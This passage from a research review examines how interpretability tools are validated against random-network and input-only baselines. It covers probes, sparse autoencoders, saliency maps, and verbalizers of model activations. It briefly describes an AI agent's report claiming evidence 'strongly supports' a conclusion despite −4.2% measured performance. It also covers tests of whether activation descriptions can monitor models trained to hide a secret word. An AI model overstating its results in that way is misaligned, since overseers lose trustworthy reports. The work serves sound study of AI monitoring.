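The false summaries usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words seem to matter most. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which covers the final token, reached 0.67. When every initial summary ended with a useless call to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The training objective therefore discourages padding much more strongly than falsehood. These were small NLAs with limited training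 data, and their claims were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the numbers may not hold for other NLAs.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld give a general reason for this. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the description is correct about what the activation represents or does. Similarly, a shelf mark is enough to find one book in a library but doesn't describe its plot.

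Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions from a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B are specific to the activations they describe. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the NLA's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The NLA's reconstructor turned each description back into an activation. The reconstruction from the right description was closer to the real activation in all 320 comparisons.

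Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in each description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping at least 96% of the words. The original now beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time across 35 cases. The standard error is 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73% and includes the 50% expected from guessing. A human reader would have a harder task, because the test compares the reconstructor's results with the real activation, which the reader never sees.

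The test depends on the NLA's original description being true, which is a serious weakness. If the original claim was already false, even a perfect judge has no reason to prefer it to a false replacement. Suppose that only a quarter of the claims were true before they were altered, which is about the rate for details in the Opus 4.6 NLA. A perfect judge would choose the original for that quarter and, by chance, for half of the rest, for a total of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. This is close to the actual result, so the low score may reflect false originals as much as a reconstructor that can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

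Finding the right activation 320 times out of 320 does not show that the details of a description are correct. Denamganaï suggests adding false alternatives to the training, so the NLA has to learn to rule them out. The experiment altered only claims about the conversation, so it did not test how well an NLA separates true from false claims about the model's processing.

### Describing the difference between two models

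The secret-word test works because the prompt stays the same while the weights change. Researchers can build this into the method by giving the verbalizer a difference,

Δ = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x),

where x is the same text for a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. Whatever both models represent in the same way cancels, including most information about the text. Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to an activation oracle, which could tell from an innocuous prompt that one model had learned to give risky financial advice.

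*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did the same with NLAs for four models. The NLAs named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned copies, and further training on differences improved the results on copies left out of that training. The most informative tokens came before the user's message. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so these activations are the same for every message, and the answer can't come from anything the user wrote.

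NLAs learn from single activations, so it isn't obvious that they can interpret a difference between activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man" to see whether the NLA would mention "queen". At the most informative position, descriptions contained the right word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. When the activation for "woman" or its equivalent didn't produce the right word by itself, the combined vector did 77 to 82% of the time.

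This shows that the NLA responds to the sign of each part. It doesn't show that the combined vector contains "queen", because a language model can complete the analogy itself. Secret words are a better test of what a vector contains, because the verbalizer can't supply them itself. On the harder task of detecting the effects of fine-tuning on bad advice, NLAs did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

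### Comparing self-explanation with explanation by another model

Another design changes the verbalizer but keeps the activation and the question the same. If a model has special access to its own workings, it should explain them better than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They fine-tuned several models to describe directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

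The training examples were latents from sparse autoencoders, with existing descriptions as the right answers. For new latents, the score is a language model's rating of how well each description matches the existing one. For whole activations, the score is the correlation between the real activity along a direction and the activity that a language model predicts from the description. Both scores are out of 100.

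| Model that writes the description | New latents | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after matching its activations to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No model: description of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 |

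The target explained itself much better than Qwen or the larger Llama explained it, but its close relatives did about as well. Matching the larger Llama's activations to the target's beforehand also removed much of the larger model's disadvantage. So the target's advantage seems to come mostly from compatible activations rather than self-knowledge. Incompatible activations may also explain why LIT's average accuracy on the six categories of facts fell to about 0.08 when Ministral interpreted activations from Llama.

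The paper also reports evidence of an advantage in predicting the effects of changing activations and of removing parts of the input. But Barez and colleagues cite negative evidence from a study in which language models predicted their own sampling temperature, which sets how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

### Allowing "untrained" as an answer

A language model can also try to interpret weights directly, with no activations and no text to recover. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as numbers and asked what the networks had learned to do. The prompts allowed Claude to answer that a network was untrained, and it identified all ten untrained networks.

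For trained networks, the answers often followed Claude's expectations. Kundu removed the input and output layers from three language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. If Kundu had tested only the English model, Claude would have been right five times out of five. In another test, four networks that controlled simple simulations all had the same number of inputs and outputs as a well-known lunar landing task, and Claude named that task in 26 of 28 attempts.

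Other answers did depend on the weights. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. In every attempt on the three language models, it also found the part that copies repeated text, which Kundu had identified separately by running the full models.

Claude recognized all ten untrained networks, but standard methods of initialization made this easier by leaving visible traces, such as weights within a fixed range or biases that are exactly zero. Claude cited these traces, so it may have recognized the method of initialization without noticing that learned structure was missing. Shuffling the trained weights, as Bricken and colleagues did, would be a harder test because it removes learned structure without making the network look freshly initialized.

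## What the cases share, and which checks should be standard

In all eight cases, a tool gave a convincing result that depended little or not at all on what the target model had learned. The cases differ in how this happened and in which measurements did reveal learning.

| Case | Randomized or withheld | What stayed nearly the same | What the output reflected | What did reveal a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
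| Saliency maps | The weights or the training labels | Guided backpropagation maps; outlines in unsigned integrated gradients maps | Edges and pixel values | Gradient and GradCAM maps; signed scores |
| Modified backpropagation | The class to explain | Maps from rules that favour positive values | The image and the lower layers | Rules that keep both signs; questions about one object among several |
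| Probes on random labels | The real labels | Accuracy of large probes | Word identity, which a probe can memorize | Selectivity of small probes; codelength |
| Probes on untrained networks and word vectors | The weights, or the whole network | Accuracy for verb tense and drug-likeness; part of the accuracy for places and dates | The input, or which words occur together | Disc colours in Othello; probes with little training data |
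| Autoencoders on random transformers | The weights | Auto-interpretability scores | Which token is present | Token entropy; board positions |
| Autoencoders with frozen parts | Training of the decoder or the encoder | One-latent probing; some auto-interpretability scores | The parts that still trained, and a large supply of random directions | Explained variance; five-latent probing |
| Causal alignments | The weights | IIA of non-linear maps | The map's own computation | Linear maps; names absent from the map's training |
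| Verbalizers | The activations, or the target's knowledge | Accuracy on factual questions | The input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge | Secret words that differ between copies of a model |

For saliency maps and for autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, most of what people saw came from the input. Large probes, non-linear maps and verbalizers have many trainable parameters of their own, which could produce the results instead of the target model.

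### Method, score or benchmark

Some of these failures come from the method itself. Guided backpropagation partly copies the image because of its rule at each ReLU, and a non-linear map can carry out the proposed algorithm by itself. A better score would expose such problems, but fixing them requires changing the method or limiting what it can do.

Other failures come from the score. The autoencoders on trained Pythia models had latents for broader patterns that those on random models lacked, but the fuzzing test gave full credit to a latent for a single word. Scores based on human judgment can have the same weakness. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines a common experiment in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. People can choose correctly by ruling out what the unit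 does not respond to. In a control version where they should have been right half the time, they did significantly better, by amounts that varied between networks. Relative to their own baselines, the vision transformer ViT-B32 scored 27% higher and ResNet-50 scored 23% higher, which reversed their original order.

A benchmark is flawed when its answers are easy to get from the input alone, as with verb tense or the currency of a named country. A tool that does no better than the baseline on such questions may still be good.

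Researchers can find out which of the three is responsible by changing one and keeping the others fixed. A probe on the untrained Othello network could detect which squares held a disc but not the discs' colours, so the result depended on the property being probed. On Pythia, the same latents looked alike under fuzzing but different under token entropy, so the result depended on the score. The categories can overlap. Guided backpropagation did respond to training when the images contained both an espresso and a baboon, so the choice of images had made a weak method look even weaker.

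### The salmon and the random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, treats many of these failures as one statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

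The error was failing to correct for the number of tests. A scanner divides the brain into many small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will pass.

The paper deliberately makes the same mistake with its random BERT and film reviews. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer's activations with whether a review is positive, and some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. Like the salmon results, these correlations are not expected to survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

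Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help with probes, because a probe can truly beat guessing even on a random network. The mistake is comparing the probe with guessing.

### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure. The examples here come from the eight cases.

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests. One unchanged autoencoder got noticeably different probing scores from one run to the next.
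- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. A linear probe for black and white discs was wrong on a fifth of the squares in the trained Othello network.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. One small XOR network had tens of thousands of consistent interpretations.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure one thing and report another, for example when they take a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network itself computes the property.

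Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and comparison with null models deals with much of the mismatch. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and gives a small example. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we set B to zero, the output still equals X, so "A produces the output" is a perfect explanation. "B produces the output" and "both produce the output" are equally good. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

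Further interventions settle which of the three explanations is right. If we set A to 1 whatever the input, the real network always outputs 1. The explanation with only B predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. Only the explanation with both units passes this test and the matching one for B. A comparison with random networks could not have distinguished the three explanations, because they all fit the original behaviour equally well and so would beat a random network by the same margin. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

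### A test against random networks

The paper's test for the mismatch problem starts with a score, such as a probe's accuracy on the trained network. Researchers then build B random networks, apply the whole method afresh to each one and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

The formula ranks the trained network's score among those of the random networks. If the trained network were just another random draw, then with B = 20 its score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places. It would come first with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest possible p. If one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 5% level. With B = 100, the smallest p is 1/101, and p stays below 0.05 as long as no more than four random networks do as well as the trained one.

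Many studies use far fewer random networks. The p-value can't fall below 1/2 with one random network, as in the studies of molecules and of activation signs, or below 1/4 with three. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) shows why a single untrained network can mislead. The paper describes small networks by geometric structures built from their responses, and compares each structure with those from three untrained networks. For one architecture, 5 of the 12 untrained structures were larger than the trained one for the same inputs, and sizes varied strongly between seeds, so a comparison with only one untrained network could have led to either conclusion about which was larger.

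Testing every layer separately can also bring back the salmon study's multiple-comparisons problem. For 12 layers, the simplest correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, so B must be at least 239. With B = 100, no layer could pass, whatever its score. It takes less computation to use the score of each network's best layer and run one test. Because the best layer is selected the same way in the trained and random networks, the comparison stays fair, and B = 20 is again enough for the single test.

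Testing against fully re-initialized null networks limits how often dead salmon artifacts occur but doesn't eliminate them, because a test at the 5% level still lets through up to one random network in 20. The paper's claim that no such artifacts can remain is therefore too strong.

### Results for three probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

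In the first case, a linear probe predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's average activation, using 1,000 sentences. The probe on trained BERT clearly beat guessing at every layer. It was not statistically distinguishable from probes on random BERTs at any layer, although its advantage over them grew in the later layers. The probe's result on these averages is therefore not evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have.

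In the second task, probes predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and random layers preserve it.

The third task uses a small Pythia model to repeat the experiment on the locations of places. The random networks keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which the random layers lowered to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. The trained layers therefore added something about location, but much of what the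 probe found was already in the embeddings.

### What each null model can detect

A network with all its weights redrawn is only one possible null model. Others keep more of the trained system, and each suits a different claim.

| Null model | What it keeps | Claim it can challenge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully re-initialized network | The input and the architecture | Training produced this result | Whether only the size of the weights matters |
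| Norm-matched random weights | Also the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their size | Learning that lies in the sizes themselves |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the embeddings learned | The layers add something to the embeddings | Whether the embeddings learned anything |
| One random block | Every other trained part | This block matters | Whether later blocks fail only because their input is unfamiliar |
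| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training produced this result | Anything learned earlier |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe's score is more than memorization or a leak | Whether training the network mattered |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles | Individual units are special | Anything a tool can find after undoing the rotation |
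| Noise instead of activations | The size and spread of the activations | The activations contain information about the input | Almost everything else |

The last null model is easy to beat. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares a probe on BERT activations with one on Gaussian noise of the same variance. The noise is unrelated to the text, so a probe on it can do no better on new examples than a guess based on how common each label is. A probe on BERT activations could beat that even if the activations only identified each word. A BERT with random weights, or static word vectors, would be much harder to beat.

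Random feature sets are another partial control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares a group of features chosen for a concept with random groups of the same size from the same layers, and presents this as an answer to the Pythia results. The comparison tests whether the chosen features matter more than others, but it can't show that training created the chosen features, because both groups come from the trained model.

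Small details in how researchers build a null model can decide the result. For example, batch normalization layers rescale activations using averages collected during training, so an untrained network has no proper averages unless someone computes them. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) revisits an earlier finding that an untrained network predicted brain scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one. The untrained network had uncalibrated averages, and it won only on 224-pixel images, not at the training size of 32 pixels. In an analysis planned in advance, the trained network won at every setting. In a replication with eight people, the untrained network was not ahead in any analysis that used that dataset's standard normalization. The paper also lists 24 of its own failed predictions and revises the earlier claims.

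A null model can also be too easy to beat because random weights have some side effect. In *The Standardization Trap* (2026), trained models for tabular data averaged 44 to 98% on a measure of how they process labels jointly, while copies with random weights averaged at most 1.7%. Random weights also change how widely a transformer spreads its attention, so the paper adjusted the random copies of two models to match the trained models' attention spread. The adjusted copies still scored far lower, which makes the result more convincing.

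### Why rotation cannot test a ridge probe

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends randomly rotating the activations as a null model that takes particularly little compute. But for some probes, including the kind the paper uses for locations, a rotation can't test anything.

A ridge regression probe predicts a property y from a matrix H, in which each row is one activation. It chooses the weights β that minimize

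‖y − Hβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where the second term penalizes large weights. A rotation Q turns H into HQ. For any weights β, the probe can use Qᵀβ instead. The predictions are the same, because HQQᵀβ = Hβ, and so is the penalty, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. Every solution for the original activations therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones, and the refitted probe makes exactly the same prediction for every input.

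For example, an activation of (3, 4) with weights (1, 2) gives a prediction of 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter turn changes the activation to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1). The prediction is still 8 + 3 = 11, and the squared length of the weights is still 5.

All B null scores then tie with the observed score, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. Every ridge probe would fail the test, however much the network had learned. In practice, rounding errors might break the ties and make p arbitrary.

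A rotation changes the result if the tool treats each entry of the activation separately. If someone claims that one unit responds to French, it is fair to ask whether a random direction would do as well. Rotation also affects a probe that penalizes the absolute values of its weights, or one that rescales each entry before fitting. Distributed alignment search learns its own rotation, so it can undo a random one.

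### Five checks for five claims

No study needs every null model. The cases instead suggest a small set of checks, each tied to what a researcher wants to claim.

A claim that training produced a result needs a comparison with random networks. Researchers should use more than one random network, refit the tool on each, and state which parts they randomized. If the claim concerns only the layers, the random networks should keep the trained embeddings. Causal experiments need the same comparison.

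The claim that activations add something to the input needs an input-only baseline. One example is the probe in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which picks one of ten emotions from a description.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 54.6 |
| Best probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

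The emotion probe's apparent advantage shrinks from 53 points to 9 when it is compared with word counts instead of shuffled labels. Researchers should make the input-only baseline as strong as they can, because beating a weak one proves little.

Flexible tools, such as large probes, non-linear maps and verbalizers, should be tested on a control task that the tool could solve by itself but the target model could not help with. The right task depends on the shortcut the tool might take, which was word identity in Hewitt and Liang's work and position in Mehrafarin and Konstas's. Some claims need both a control task and an input-only baseline, as *Excess Separability* argues for comparisons between two sets of test questions.

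To check that a description is about a particular model, researchers can keep the prompt and the tool the same and replace the target with a model that differs in a known way. The secret-word test did this with 20 copies. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) did it with an AI that read the weights of image classifiers. With the same wording and network shape, the AI described a classifier of small colour photographs when given one set of weights, and greyscale strokes when given weights trained on handwritten Japanese characters. But the AI also wrote that it couldn't tell cat from dog from the weights, and relied on the usual order of the classes in the colour dataset. The swap shows that part of the description came from the weights. A second swap, with the order of the classes changed, could test whether the rest did too.

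Models built for such tests may not be typical. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the way researchers train these models strongly affects how well interpretability tools work on them. A swap is therefore more convincing if it works on models trained in several ways.

A claim that something is absent needs a positive control, a case where the researcher knows the property is present and the tool finds it. The verbalizers' scores of zero on invented people were hard to interpret because nobody had shown that the facts were readable from those activations. Good positive controls include artificial data with known features, images in which only one object determines the answer, and networks trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The control should resemble the real case, because an activation oracle that can reveal "moon" may still miss "leaf" if it was trained on a model that was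 hiding "leaf".

### How large the difference is

A low p-value shows that a score is higher than random networks usually reach, but not how much higher. The figure of 25 standard deviations for Pythia's final layers is the difference divided by the spread among the random networks. It would be 25 for a difference of 0.1 in R² with a spread of 0.004, and also for a difference of 0.01 with a spread of 0.0004, though few people would care about a difference that small.

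The opposite can also happen. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests REVE, a network trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. On one dataset, probes on three versions of the network with random weights scored 0.691, 0.696 and 0.687, while a probe on the trained network scored 0.793. With three random networks, p can't fall below 0.25, but the difference is more than ten times the range of the random scores, so the choice of random weights is unlikely to explain it. On another dataset, the random networks scored higher than the trained one, and the paper concludes that the benefit of training depends on the task.

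One simple measure of size is the share of a tool's gain over guessing that the baseline doesn't reach:

(score − baseline) / (score − guessing).

| Result | Score | Baseline | Guessing | Share beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness of molecules (R²) | 0.586 | 0.581, random network | 0 | 1% |
| Emotions in descriptions | 63.6% | 54.6%, word counts | 10% | 17% |
| Brain recordings, one dataset | 0.793 | 0.691, random network | 0.5 | 35% |
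| Discs in Othello, nonlinear probe | 98.3% | 74.6%, random network | 61.8% | 65% |

These shares are based on different scores and baselines, so the ranking is rough. They can also understate progress when a baseline is already very accurate. In the study by Zhang and Bowman, training added only 3 points to part-of-speech accuracy but removed almost half of the errors. Papers should therefore report the raw scores for the tool, the baseline and guessing, along with the spread between random networks.

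### Objections

A random network is too crude to be the only null model, because nobody thinks a working language model is random, and its activations may differ from random ones in size, spread and many other uninteresting ways. But this objection doesn't apply when a tool gives the same result on both networks, since those extra differences should have made them easier to tell apart.

When the results do differ, the objection is stronger, and a second trained network may be the better comparison. Jiang used transformers trained on the same brackets for a different task. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares how well small models trained on stories and models trained on computer code predict people's brain responses to language. This is its main comparison because both kinds of model go through the same training and evaluation. It also uses random networks as a matched reference,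 to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

Another objection is that beating a random network is a low bar, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees. The check is still useful, because guided backpropagation, fuzzing scores and non-linear alignments all failed it in important cases, years after some of them had become popular.

A related view is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the better methods are themselves statistical remedies. Small probes limit how much a tool can fit, and random baselines are null models. This is fair, but fixing guided backpropagation requires a different calculation, which no statistical test can provide.

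The paper exempts studies of how people use explanations from these requirements. It also exempts exploratory work, since the purpose of that work is to produce hypotheses. Exempting exploratory work seems right as long as the results are treated as hypotheses. When descriptions of Claude's activations pointed to a flaw in the training data, the researchers didn't need to compare against a random network, because they could check the data directly. Without such a check, an intriguing list of latents justifies another experiment but isn't a finding about the model.

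The most practical objection is the amount of compute these checks need. The paper answers that nobody has to retrain the target model, that shuffled labels and re-initialized blocks take little compute, and that 20 random networks are enough. This is convincing for probes but less so for tools that need long training. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each autoencoder, so 20 refits would take about 240 GPU-hours for a single layer. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 GPU-hours for a set of cross-layer transcoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers all layers, on a model with 9 billion parameters. Twenty refits would take almost 77,000 GPU-hours.

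For such tools, a reasonable compromise is to use two or three random networks and report the difference clearly. Researchers can also run the full test on a smaller model of the same family, but the result may not hold for the larger model, since the Pythia results changed with size.

Access to models also limits which checks researchers can run. They can make a random network from the architecture alone, but to compare seeds or stages of training they need models that developers rarely release. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges this and suggests using Pythia and OLMo 2 in the meantime. It adds that not every study needs every comparison.

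### What surveys ask for and what papers do

Barez and colleagues complain that many papers don't compare new methods with simple alternatives such as random activations or individual units. Their proposed standard checks five things: whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. The baselines they list are random directions, principal components, individual units and supervised probes, all of which can come from the trained model. They don't list an untrained network, but for probes they do recommend control tasks and a comparison with probes on random representations.

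A tool could do well on all five parts and still describe something that was there before training. For example, the latent for "trainers" in the untrained Pythia model is easy to understand, and it may well be stable and have a real effect on later layers. The five parts test whether an explanation is good, so the standard should also include a comparison with a random network to test whether the explanation describes something learned.

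Other proposals have the same gap. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) sets out five stages, including preregistered hypotheses, causal tests and tests on unfamiliar text, but none includes an untrained network. The causal stage did reveal a weakness in a demonstration on GPT-2. Fifteen latents responded selectively to particular names, but the model still chose the right name in 98% of test prompts with all fifteen removed.

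Researchers who have studied random baselines directly recommend further checks. Heap and colleagues call for routine randomized baselines and for measures of how abstract a latent is. Korznikov and colleagues offer their frozen autoencoders as a protocol others can reuse.

Audits suggest that published work often lacks these checks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers that use causal language. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims or a test that could have refuted them, though three had a partial check. Eight wholly or partly treated a good validation score as if it established the cause. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts don't represent the whole field. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people worked from titles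 and abstracts, which might well omit assumptions or controls that the full paper describes.

A broader review, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), used a language model to classify papers from major conferences. Most papers proposed new methods, and relatively few gave formal definitions or tested explanations with people. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated interpretability research, including work by AI agents, by rerunning it. The most common inconsistency was a missing test of statistical significance. In one case, a report said the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion even though the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%.

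None of these audits counts how many papers use a random network, so we don't know how common the check is. Besides Nalagatla and colleagues, researchers working on brain recordings, molecules and tabular data also used it in 2026. Several of these studies reported that the untrained network did as well as the trained one on some task, which readers could not have learned from the trained network's score alone.
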